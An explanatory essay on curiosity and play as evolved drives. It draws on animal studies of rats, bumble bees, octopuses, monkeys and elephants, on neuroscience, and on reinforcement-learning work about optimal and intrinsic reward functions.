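# Curiosity and play as evolved drives, and the abilities they produced beyond the needs of survival

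## What are curiosity and play, and are they built in?

Curiosity is the drive to seek information or new experience, whether or not one expects to use it. Play is repeated, self-rewarding behaviour that is not fully functional at the time and occurs when an animal is relaxed. Humans show both at every age, and many other species show them too. Monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles, young rats wrestle, and ravens toy with objects. Biologists and psychologists have studied these behaviours since the nineteenth century, and about three decades ago computer scientists began building something like curiosity into learning machines.

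Curiosity and play seem odd from an evolutionary standpoint. Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when they improve fitness, which is success in leaving surviving descendants or copies of one's genes. Yet a monkey that opens a latch with nothing behind it spends time and energy without gaining food, a mate or shelter. Curiosity may be a habit that each animal learns because exploring has led it to food before. Alternatively, exploring and playing may be drives, which are built-in motivations that make an activity or outcome rewarding without prior learning. Hunger is a drive, whereas a cat's fondness for the sound of a tin opener is learned. The evidence favours the view that curiosity and play are drives, although it is stronger for some species than for others, and brain studies add less to it than one might expect.

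### Recognising play

People recognise play in a dog without effort, mostly because the dog acts, and seems to feel, as they do when they play. That method is no use for a turtle or an insect. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, sets out five criteria that do not depend on sympathy with the animal. A behaviour has to meet all five, each in at least one respect, before an observer can confidently count it as play:

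1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it appears. Some of its elements, or some of its targets, contribute nothing to survival at the time.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable, rewarding or done for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version of the same behaviour in form or timing. It may be incomplete, exaggerated or awkward, or it may appear early in life.
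4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigid form, during at least part of its development.
5. It starts when the animal is fed, healthy and free of serious stress, and when no strong urge to feed, mate or escape competes with it. Mild stress, including boredom, may encourage it.

Burghardt leaves pleasure and fun out of his one-sentence summary of these criteria because it is hard to tell whether a fish is having fun. By his account, much human behaviour meets the criteria, from gourmet cooking to doodling. So does the behaviour of a Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington, who shook old shoes as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them, and played tug-of-war with her favourite keeper.

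Play fighting in young rats is a clear example of play. *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats* describes how each rat competes to nuzzle the nape of the other's neck with its snout, though its immediate survival doesn't depend on reaching it. Play fighting also differs in form from serious fighting. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* that the rat with the advantage may voluntarily give it up, so that the defender gets a turn to attack. According to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, domesticated rats play repeatedly from about 17 days old until sexual maturity, giving 50 kHz calls that researchers associate with positive emotion. Rats also come to prefer an area where they have had social play, which is evidence that they find it rewarding, as St John Wallis, Mendl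 and colleagues (2025) review in *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*. Play also depends on a relaxed setting, since rodents play less, or stop for a time, when researchers deprive them of food, restrain them or expose them to the odour of a predator.

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) applied the same five criteria to an animal that seems much less likely to play. Colleagues had earlier trained bumble bees to roll balls for a reward, and noticed that bees also rolled balls lying in the tunnel to their food, though there was room to walk past. So the team built an arena with an unobstructed path from the nest to sugar solution and pollen. They put nine small wooden balls that could roll on one side of the path and nine stuck to the floor on the other. Over 18 days, 45 bees rolled balls 910 times, and one of those bees accounted for 117 of the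 rolls. Before their first roll, bees entered the two areas about equally often. Afterwards they entered the area with movable balls 1,467 times and the other area 952 times.

The researchers then considered other explanations for ball rolling. The bees were not looking for food, since none bit a ball or extended its tongue to one, and they kept rolling balls after they had found the feeders. Males did not try to mate with the balls. The bees were not clearing clutter either, because they rolled balls in all directions, including towards the path. Ball rolling did not get faster with practice, whereas flower handling does. Rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds, unlike the fixed, repetitive pacing of a caged bear. The bees had constant access to food, and nobody handled them during the experiment.

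A separate experiment tested whether ball rolling is rewarding. For two days, 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, and only one of the colours ever came with balls. Each bee then chose once between two empty chambers, one of each colour. Bees tended to choose the colour that had come with balls, though they also had a general preference for yellow. The effect is statistically modest (P = 0.026), and much of the argument depends on it, because without it the rolling could be a clumsy response to an obstacle. *Seeking motivation and reward* defines a reward as anything that prompts and reinforces approach, with no reference to conscious experience, and in that sense the balls were rewarding whether or not the bees enjoyed them. The experiment does not show that rolling feels good to bees, though Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that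 it has "actual hedonic value" for them. The researchers also accept that captive bees may roll balls because they have nothing better to do, and they leave open whether wild bees do anything similar.

In what Harvard describes as exploratory, play-like behaviour, fruit flies learned the physical properties of balls and came to prefer some over others. These preferences weakened when researchers silenced one type of brain cell. The research is better evidence of learning through exploration than of play, because it addresses few of Burghardt's criteria for play.

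The requirement that play occur in a relaxed setting is the most problematic. Webber and Lee (2020), in *Play in Elephants*, expected captive calves to play less than wild ones but found the opposite. Captive Asian calves spent the most time playing and wild African calves the least, although the African calves had the most playmates. Webber and Lee suggest that wild calves must keep moving to find food, avoid predators and stay with their families, while captive calves may play for stimulation in a dull environment. They also cite an association between play and severe stress in riding-school horses. Burghardt's allowance for boredom fits the elephants' play but hardly the horses'. The criterion still helps observers exclude pacing and rocking, which stress can produce, but a playing animal is not necessarily relaxed.

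Elephants also show how close play is to curiosity. Webber and Lee could not cleanly separate object play from exploration, and they counted exploration as play only when the calf repeated it, exaggerated it, and added the postures or calls of play. St John Wallis and colleagues discuss a recent proposal that play evolved as a by-product of exploration, meaning that exploration was selected and play came along with it. The reward for both seems to lie in the activity itself, which raises the question of where that reward comes from.

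### Built-in reward and learned reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from reward, has precise terms for that question. An agent (an animal, a robot or a program) is in some situation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The rule that assigns this number to each situation or action is the reward function, and the agent learns to maximise the total reward it expects over its lifetime. Since rewards often arrive late, many agents also learn a value for each situation, which is an estimate of how much reward will follow from it. They adjust the estimate whenever things turn out better or worse than expected. Suppose a rat finds food, its reward, at the end of a maze. On later runs the last corridor gains value because food follows it, and then the corridor before that gains value because it leads to the last one. The rat comes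 to prefer corridors that contain no food because their values have changed, while its reward function has stayed the same.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, match these two quantities to two kinds of reward that psychologists recognise in animals. A primary reward, such as food, works through processes that evolution has hard-wired. A secondary reward, such as the corridor or the tin opener, becomes rewarding because it predicts a primary one. Psychologists also distinguish intrinsic reward, which comes from an activity such as exploring, from extrinsic reward, which comes from a result such as getting food. Singh and colleagues reject the idea that extrinsic rewards are the built-in ones and intrinsic rewards are acquired. They also argue that intrinsic rewards can't be defined as those that come from inside the animal, because every reward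 signal arises there. Even the reward from food depends on the animal's internal state, since food rewards a hungry rat more than a full one. Curiosity is an intrinsic reward by definition, but whether it is a primary reward has to be settled by experiment.

A small study of octopuses shows how easily food can confound a test for play. Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025), in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, trained nine animals to unscrew the cap of a test tube to get a shrimp, and three learned to do it. All three then released the floating cap into the tank's current, reached out to catch it, and released it again, more than five times in a row. Jarmoluk and Pelled judged this to be play by Burghardt's criteria. But the cap had repeatedly been paired with food, so it may have become a secondary reward. Against that reading, the octopuses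 ignored the tube, which also floated and had also held shrimp, and they turned to the cap only after eating. The study didn't test a cap that had never been associated with food, and it recorded just eight episodes of play in three animals, so its evidence is suggestive.

### Hull's theory and the findings that broke it

Clark Hull, an American psychologist of the mid-twentieth century, held that all motivation comes from bodily need, directly or by association. He modelled his theory on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or water content steady. In the theory, a bodily deficit, such as a lack of food or water, creates a primary drive, which energises behaviour. Behaviour that reduces the deficit also reduces the drive, and this reduction reinforces the behaviour, making the animal more likely to repeat it. Anything that regularly accompanies the reduction becomes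 a reinforcer itself. Hull could therefore hope to explain everything an animal does with a short list of needs and one learning mechanism. But the theory also implies that an animal with no unmet needs has no reason to act when it faces something that has never predicted the relief of a need.

In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles with no reward for solving them, and he argued that psychologists had to recognise a drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues collect similar findings. Under certain conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. Rats will cross a painful electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Experimenters can even use the chance to explore as a reward when teaching an animal something else. Eating also fits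 poorly with the theory that animals act only to meet bodily needs, since they eagerly eat some foods that do nothing evident for their tissues, and they still prefer one food to another when they are not hungry.

Defenders of Hull could reply that exploring and handling might be secondary rewards, which animals come to value because they have led to food. Every adult rat has found food by moving about, and every adult monkey has got food by handling things. This argument is hard to refute with adult animals, and Harlow's monkey experiments do not refute it by themselves.

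Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who spent much of his career on curiosity, thought that the evidence contradicted the reply. As it accumulated, he wrote, it seemed "less and less likely that this behavior could be a derivative of hunger", or of thirst, sexual appetite, pain or fear. He argued that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with the relief of any need. Exploration also persists in a way that a secondary reward does not. A secondary reward loses its power unless the thing it predicts keeps turning up, so a cat eventually stops coming to a tin opener that no longer produces food. The opportunity to explore keeps its effect in experiments that never pair it with food again.

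Persistence is a better argument than timing. The timing argument depends on how many pairings an infant would need, and infants feed many times a day. Persistence is a direct test because a secondary reward should lose its effect when it is no longer paired with a primary reward, and exploration does not.

A third kind of evidence, which Berlyne did not have, is the age at which bumble bees play. To test whether bees roll fewer balls after a few days because they are older or because the balls are no longer new, Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave balls to bees at most three days old and to bees at least ten days old. Eleven of the 13 young bees rolled balls, compared with 14 of the 33 older ones. Averaged over every bee in the group, the young bees rolled balls 11 times and the older bees 4 times. Among females, rolling peaked early and then fell as foraging rose. If the bees had learned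 the habit from food, it should have strengthened as they gathered more. We would expect this link to age if development brings on the behaviour.

Hull's theory held that drives come from deficits in the tissues, but leaving a latch unopened causes no deficit in a monkey's tissues. Adding an exploration drive to the theory, as Harlow more or less proposed, would therefore leave little of it except the idea that some rewards are primary. Singh and colleagues conclude that the weight of evidence puts exploration, manipulation and similar behaviour among these primary rewards. They note that nobody doubted that cautious exploring helps an animal to feed and to escape. The dispute was over whether each animal learns that exploring is useful or is born finding it rewarding. Settling that does not yet explain why selection would have favoured an inborn reward.

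### Evidence from the brain

If information is a reward in its own right, the brain's reward system should respond to it. The best-known reward signal in mammals comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which fire in a brief burst when a reward arrives unexpectedly. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains that, more generally, these neurons signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Reinforcement learning algorithms use the same quantity to update their estimates.

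In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka tested whether macaques want information they cannot use. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments of this kind. The animal chooses between two options. After a short delay, both lead by chance to either a large reward or a small one or none. One option immediately shows a cue that reveals which outcome is coming, while the other shows an uninformative cue. Monkeys prefer the informative option, even though they cannot use the information to change the outcome. The dopamine neurons that signal the value of food and water also signaled the value the monkeys placed on the information. Monkeys want the information more when the outcome is more uncertain, and they want it sooner rather than later. Rats, mice and humans also prefer the informative option, and pigeons and starlings choose it even when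 it yields a fifth as much food.

Researchers disagree about what the animals in these experiments are seeking. One view is that they want to remove uncertainty, which would make the behaviour a relative of human curiosity. Another is that they are drawn to good news and the behaviour is not curiosity. The cue that announces food becomes a secondary reward through its association with food, while the cue that announces no food has little effect, so animals prefer the informative option overall. The two views can be separated by testing whether animals also seek out bad news, which reduces uncertainty just as well. Pigeons do not appear to. Rats preferred the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announced the food, which suggests that they value the information too. Goldfish showed no preference for advance information, which Ajuwon and colleagues take as a hint that association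 alone is not always enough and that some species have evolved a specialised mechanism for reducing uncertainty. *The value of what's to come* proposes another explanation, that the pleasure of looking forward to a reward has its own value and surprising good news amplifies it.

The dopamine finding shows that a monkey's brain uses the same kind of signal for information as for water. It cannot show that the monkey was born that way, because the animals had been trained, and dopamine neurons respond to learned predictors of reward as well as to reward itself. Berlyne's behavioural argument still gives more support to the claim that curiosity is built in.

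In 2021 Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues let mice choose freely between new objects and food. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes selected neurons respond to light, to switch on cells in the zona incerta, a thin layer of tissue deep in the brain. These cells release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons. When the cells were active, the mice preferred the new objects to the food and investigated other mice more. In *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior* (2024), Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues traced a pathway from this region to the cuneiform nucleus, which helps to control walking and running, and found that it promotes exploration. This begins to explain how interest in something new leads an animal to move towards it.

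The zona incerta is involved in more than curiosity. According to the review *Zona incerta*, stimulating the region's GABA neurons can set off binge-like eating in mice, destroying them reduces food intake over the long term, and they also take part in hunting. These neurons may drive approach to things in general, including new objects, or the region may contain separate groups of cells for food, prey and novelty. Either way, the taste for novelty shares neurons, or at least a brain region, with appetites that everyone accepts are built in.

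Play also seems to be built in. In rats it engages circuits along the whole length of the central nervous system, according to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*, which suggests that it is not a late addition confined to the outer layers of the brain. *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior*, published in 2026, identifies one such circuit. The researchers tested rats 32 to 35 days old, the age at which social play peaks. Each rat lived alone for a day and then spent ten minutes with a partner of the same age, sex and strain, while a scorer who did not know which treatment the rat had received timed its play. The pathway starts in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of the midbrain's dopamine neurons, and it regulated play through different mechanisms in males and females. *The neurobiology of play*, a review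 from the same year, notes that male rats also play more often and more vigorously than females. A built-in drive can therefore vary in strength and wiring within a species.

### What people learn to be curious about

A built-in drive does not determine what a person will be curious about. Much of what people mean by curiosity is the wish to know some particular thing, which Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, call specific curiosity. The distinction between exploring to learn something in particular and exploring to relieve boredom goes back to Berlyne, who doubted that relieving boredom had much to do with curiosity. George Loewenstein, an American economist and psychologist, described specific curiosity as attention to an information gap between what a person knows and wants to know.

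Such a gap requires prior knowledge. Ady and colleagues describe a known unknown as a concept of the missing thing that a person assembles from concepts they already have. Someone who wonders why a chess champion gave up a rook has to know what a rook is, that it is worth keeping, and that champions seldom lose one by accident. A person who has never seen chess may notice the move without wondering about it. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental. Almost everything that goes into such a question is learned, so the question cannot be innate, even if the pull towards an answer is.

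Learning also shapes curiosity through the mechanism that gives value to a corridor in a maze. Ady and colleagues describe a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes straight back to the bookshop for a different book, without knowing what it will contain. The shop has become attractive because it has supplied things worth being curious about. In the terms of Singh and colleagues, satisfying curiosity is the primary reward and the bookshop is a secondary one. A laboratory, a chess club or a school subject can become appealing in the same way, and a subject that has only produced boredom can lose its appeal. Two people with equally strong drives may therefore end up with almost no interests in common.

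Scholars disagree about how much of this applies to other animals. The philosopher Ilhan Inan argues that animals, and children who do not yet speak, are capable only of instinctive novelty seeking and exploration, because true curiosity requires a concept of what one does not know. Ady and colleagues think this conclusion is hasty, given how little anyone understands about concepts in minds without language. The experiments with puzzles, grids and advance information support a built-in reward for novelty and, in some species, for information. They do not settle the disagreement, because a monkey could have both rewards without forming a question.

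## Why would evolution reward exploring itself?

Fitness depends on descendants, but an animal rewarded only for producing them would learn very little. Many animals die before they breed and would never receive the reward. The rest would receive it long after the behaviour that made it possible, and could not tell whether to credit a good nest site, a meal the previous winter or a predator they avoided when young. Distant rewards are a problem for learning programs too. A typical program cuts the weight of a reward by 1 per cent for every step it lies in the future, so a reward 100 steps away keeps a little over a third of its weight and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none.

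The reward would also come too rarely. In a stable population each couple leaves two surviving offspring on average, which is a tiny sample to learn from. The economists Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a worked example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. An individual with no inborn preference tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A wins the trial with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual settles on A two times in three. An individual born liking A always chooses it. If we count only the offspring that follow the choice, the born preference yields 5/3 on average and the experiment 14/9. This advantage of about 7 per cent per generation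 is enough for the first lineage to double relative to the second in about ten generations.

Local conditions, such as where food can be found this year, change too fast for selection to fit an animal's behavior to them, but the animal can observe them. Selection therefore gives the animal drives, which determine what it wants, and the animal learns how to satisfy them where it lives. Robson and Robalino compare this to a firm whose owner cannot follow the daily work, and so writes a contract that makes the manager want high profits and leaves the decisions to the manager. This does not yet explain why exploring should be one of the things an animal wants.

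### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues turned this into a problem that a computer can solve. Their optimal reward framework consists of two searches, one inside the other. The inner search is a single life, in which an agent learns from its reward function in one environment. Its fitness plays no part in what it learns. The outer search stands in for evolution. It tries many reward functions, scores each by the fitness of the agents that learn from it, and keeps the best. In symbols:

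r\* = arg max over r ∈ R of E[ F(h) ], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

Here A is the agent, including its way of learning and all its limitations, and R is the set of reward functions it could have. P is the range of environments it might face, and e is one of them, picked at random. The history h is everything that happens in the agent's life in e when it learns from the reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. E is the average over environments and chance events. The best reward function, r\*, is the one in R that gives this particular agent the highest average fitness across these environments.

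The set R always includes the function that rewards fitness directly, so the highest-scoring function in R can never score lower than that one. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about animals. Whether another function scores higher, and by how much, depends on the agent and its world, and Singh and colleagues tested this in experiments.

Singh and colleagues expected evolution and individual learning to play different roles. Evolution can build into the reward function whatever stays the same across environments, such as the fact that food comes in boxes. Each individual has to learn whatever differs between environments, such as where the boxes are. The framework also treats curiosity and hunger alike, because exploring and eating both only predict descendants. Even sex only predicts them, though more directly than childhood play does. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic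 and extrinsic rewards differ in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour is linked to fitness.

### The boxes world

The first experiment uses a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two of the grid's four corners contain boxes, which stay in place throughout an agent's life but differ in position between lives. The agent can move one square at a time, open a closed box, or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escapes, so the agent must eat on the step right after opening it. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step, and once closed it holds food again. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step, and it is hungry the rest of the time.

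The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the two boxes. They scored the functions by simulating many lives in randomly chosen layouts. For each function they tried a range of learning speeds and amounts of random behaviour and kept the best score, so a low score is unlikely to come from a poor choice of these settings.

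The experiment had two versions. In one, boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, an extreme model of a childhood with time to play but nothing yet to gain from it. The table shows the best function in each version, next to the best function that distinguishes only between having just eaten and not.

| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best for eating alone | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best for eating alone |
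|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
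| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food is available throughout the agent's life, the best reward function gives it 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open. When food comes late, the best function subtracts 0.05 for each hungry step, but only 0.01 if a box is half-open, so opening a box gains the agent 0.04. That is much less than the 0.5 or 0.3 for a meal, but there are no meals in the first half of life, and 0.04 is enough to keep the agent running between the corners and opening empty boxes, which teaches it the way to each box. Singh, Lewis and Barto first described the experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They reported that agents with this function ate at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to discover that opening boxes leads to food.

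The best reward function also led agents to a better way of feeding. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking between boxes takes fewer, so going back and forth yields more food than waiting. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

Even reward functions based only on eating encourage some exploring. The best of them give a slightly negative reward for hunger. Because the agent's estimates start close to zero, anything it tries while hungry soon looks worse than what it hasn't tried, so it tries the alternatives. Functions that give exactly zero for hunger lack this effect, which is presumably why they did much worse. The best function overall therefore outperformed one that already encouraged some exploring.

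Some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often than the best function did, but those agents ate less because they did not take the time to eat the food they had uncovered. Opening boxes raises fitness only when it leads to eating, so a reward for opening them can be too strong. This is a small model of overshoot, activity that goes beyond what the drive behind it was selected for.

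In 2009 Singh and colleagues had also built a world in which the balance was easier to measure. Food lies in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best function that rewarded only eating gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry but not thirsty. Fitness was highest when the difference between these two rewards was 0.04, and it fell quickly when the difference was larger or smaller. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, agents drank a lot and ate too seldom. A drive for something that is only a means to fitness can therefore be too strong as well as too weak.

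If the boxes stayed empty for good, Singh and colleagues' best agent should go on opening them until it died, with a fitness of zero. They did not run that experiment, but the result follows from how they built the agent. Neither its reward function nor its view of the situation includes the time, so it cannot tell its first 10,000 steps from those in a world where food never comes. Opening a box remains worth 0.04 whether or not food follows, because the reward is primary and does not fade as a learned one would. Learning could not correct this, because the agent would already be getting as much reward as its world offers. Only the outer search could, by selecting other reward functions in later generations, and only if opening boxes reduced fitness. Otherwise, in a world where no agent ever eats, every reward function would score the same.

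### The foraging world

The second experiment uses a smaller world and an agent that plans. A 3 by 3 grid contains three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent cannot see a worm until it is on the same square. It counts what has followed each of its actions, builds a model of the world from the counts, and follows the plan that is best under that model. But it wrongly plans as if only what it can currently observe mattered. It therefore doesn't keep track of which corridors it has just checked, and its model predicts food where it has found food before, even if it has only just eaten there.

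The reward function has two parts:

r = β<sub>F</sub> × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β<sub>c</sub> × (1 − 1/c)

In the second part, c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action from one step ago adds no reward, repeating one from two steps ago adds half the maximum, and repeating one from ten steps ago adds nine tenths. The weights β<sub>F</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> set how much eating and variety count. The search for the best pair found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety, so an action that the agent had not tried for a long time gave nearly seven times as much reward as eating a worm.

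| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not tried recently | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The averages come from 200 simulated worlds. Agents rewarded only for eating got stuck in most of them. Random wandering did better because it eventually led into other corridors. Agents rewarded for variety searched the corridors systematically and never stopped. In most applications of reinforcement learning, exploring is a phase to get through as quickly as possible, but here the worm keeps moving, so the agent has to search for as long as it lives.

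The agent with the best reward function still had the same faulty model, which predicted food where there was none, but the reward for variety was strong enough to pull it away. The gap between 1.1 and 408.7 therefore measures how well a reward for exploring can make up for one particular defect, not how much curiosity adds to the fitness of a real animal, which would probably leave an empty corridor eventually.

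### Ignorance and the value of drives

If a reward for exploring compensates for a defect, an agent without defects should have no use for it. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had already reached that conclusion in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) by asking why people care about anything other than having successful descendants. They argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Valuing eating or sex for its own sake could only distort its choices. An agent without that understanding benefits from wanting these intermediate things.

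Their model makes the argument precise. An agent meets an opportunity, such as a risky chance to eat, and accepts or rejects it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. It follows with probability p if the agent accepts and with probability q if it rejects, but the agent has only rough impressions of both. It values success at 1, and selection can also attach a value y to the act of accepting. If δ is the agent's estimate of p − q, the agent accepts when y + δ is greater than zero. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of y that maximises fitness satisfies

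E{ p − q | δ = −y } = 0

This means that when the agent is exactly undecided, the two options should actually be equally good on average. Selection therefore favours a liking or a dislike for the act itself (a nonzero y) unless options the agent judges equally good really are so on average.

In one of their examples, rejecting always has a 1/3 chance of success, but the agent's impression of that chance is pure noise, anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of success from accepting varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. When the two chances look equal to the agent, accepting succeeds half the time on average, so its chance of success is 1/6 higher than that of rejecting. The best correction is to set y at 1/3, so that the agent gets enjoyment from accepting itself that is worth a third of success.

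Samuelson and Swinkels use steak and sex as examples, but their model seems to fit exploring at least as well. The effort of opening a latch is immediate and easy to feel, while the benefit may come much later, in a form the animal cannot foresee. If animals tend to undervalue exploring when they are undecided, those that enjoy it will leave more descendants. The model also implies that an animal doesn't need a drive toward something whose benefits it already understands. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to like courtship. By the same reasoning, an inborn taste for exploring should be most useful where the benefits are hardest to predict.

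Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust a taste much more easily than it can give animals better knowledge. Suppose some individuals like carrots slightly more than others do. Those whose liking works out best leave more descendants, however complicated the link between carrots and reproduction. To replace the taste with knowledge, selection would have to build an understanding of vitamin A, and of its effects on health and fertility, into the brain. Nor could an individual learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time to use that knowledge. In the model, even when selection chooses the best possible rule for turning impressions into beliefs, a liking for certain acts will almost always still help, as long as the agent has to use that one rule in many different situations.

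Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the same idea in the foraging world. In their first experiment, the agent could see the worm, but they limited how many steps ahead it could plan. For each limit, they searched for the best reward function. An agent that could not plan at all acted randomly whatever its reward. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, did as well as possible with a reward for worms alone. For agents between these two limits, a reward for actions not tried recently helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

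They then hid the worm again and compared the agent that had the best reward function with one that kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal. Over 200,000 steps, the first agent ate 0.0745 worms per step and the second ate 0.1153, about 55% more. The second agent didn't need to like variety, because it went to unchecked corridors knowing the worm could be there. An agent can therefore explore either because it enjoys exploring or because it expects to find food that way. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the advantage of special rewards shrinks as agents become less limited. Their experiments support the conjecture in very small worlds, and it agrees with what Samuelson and Swinkels proved for a single choice.

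A short life is another such limitation. With enough time in an unchanging world, Singh and colleagues' box-opening agent could learn the best behaviour from a reward only for eating. But its fitness is the number of meals in its whole life, including the time it spends learning. A temporary reward for exploring, to help the young learn faster, would not be enough. Designers of learning programs use such aids, called shaping rewards, which leave the best long-run behaviour unchanged. Their effect wears off with experience, so in the boxes world it might disappear before the food arrived. In the foraging world they would fail completely, because the planning agent already follows the best plan it can find for a reward only for eating, and that plan gets it stuck. The reward for exploring has to last, which matches the evidence from animals that the opportunity to explore keeps its effect.

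### The limits of the experiments and the searches that followed

Singh and colleagues made their worlds small so that every step would be easy to follow, and they made choices that helped exploring to emerge. They included the state of the boxes in the reward function so that playing with boxes could be rewarded, and the time since each action because they expected a reward for systematic searching to work well. They set the chance of a box closing so that running between the two boxes would be a good strategy. The experiments therefore show that selection can favour a reward for exploring when one is available, but not how such a reward would first arise.

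The search was also unlike evolution because in the boxes world it went through a list of thousands of candidates, while natural selection has to work from small changes to what already exists. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with genetic programming, which produces new candidates by varying the programs that have done best so far. In the world with food and water, the evolved reward functions beat the best one from the list. Niekum then gave the search two to four irrelevant variables. It learned to ignore them, and they slowed its progress relatively little.

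Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further by using no hand-picked features. Their reward function is a neural network that takes the agent's whole history as input, including task rewards. After each stretch of learning, they adjusted the network in the direction that would have raised the agent's total lifetime task reward. Each new agent starts from scratch and learns only from the network's rewards.

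In one of their worlds, an invisible goal stays in the same place throughout a life of 200 attempts but moves between lives. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places. Once the agent had found the goal, the network stopped rewarding exploration and rewarded returning to the goal, because this world had only one goal to find. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal, which made it harder to reach. In another world, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent for sticking to the object it currently preferred.

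These results support the framework more strongly than the box-opening simulation does, because nobody built in the idea that novelty might matter. They also show that curiosity need not persist after it stops being useful. The box-opening agent would never stop opening boxes because its reward function has no memory. A reward function that keeps a record of the agent's life can reward exploring at one time and not at another. The simulations cannot show how far animals' reward systems do this.

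Zheng and colleagues also compared inheriting a reward with inheriting behaviour. A method that passed on trained behaviour did better than the learned reward as long as nothing about the agent changed. The researchers then swapped the effects of the agent's movements, so that left became right and up became down. The inherited behaviour transferred poorly, while the learned reward still worked. The learned reward also worked for agents that used a different learning method. An inherited drive takes effect more slowly than an instinct, because the animal has to learn how to satisfy it, but it still works after changes that make the instinct useless. This may be one reason selection works through drives in animals whose bodies and surroundings vary.

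Researchers have since extended the idea. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019) deals with periods of practice in which the task gives no reward and the surroundings differ from those of the eventual test, much like the first half of life in the boxes world. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains one program to propose reward functions and scores each one by how well an agent trained on it performs. In *Habitats* (2026), a population of reward functions evolves together, each paired with an agent that learns from it. A pair survives only if its agent scores higher on its reward function than the other agents do, and higher than random behaviour. This drops the original framework's outside measure of fitness, so it is a way of generating varied goals rather than a model of how animals got theirs.

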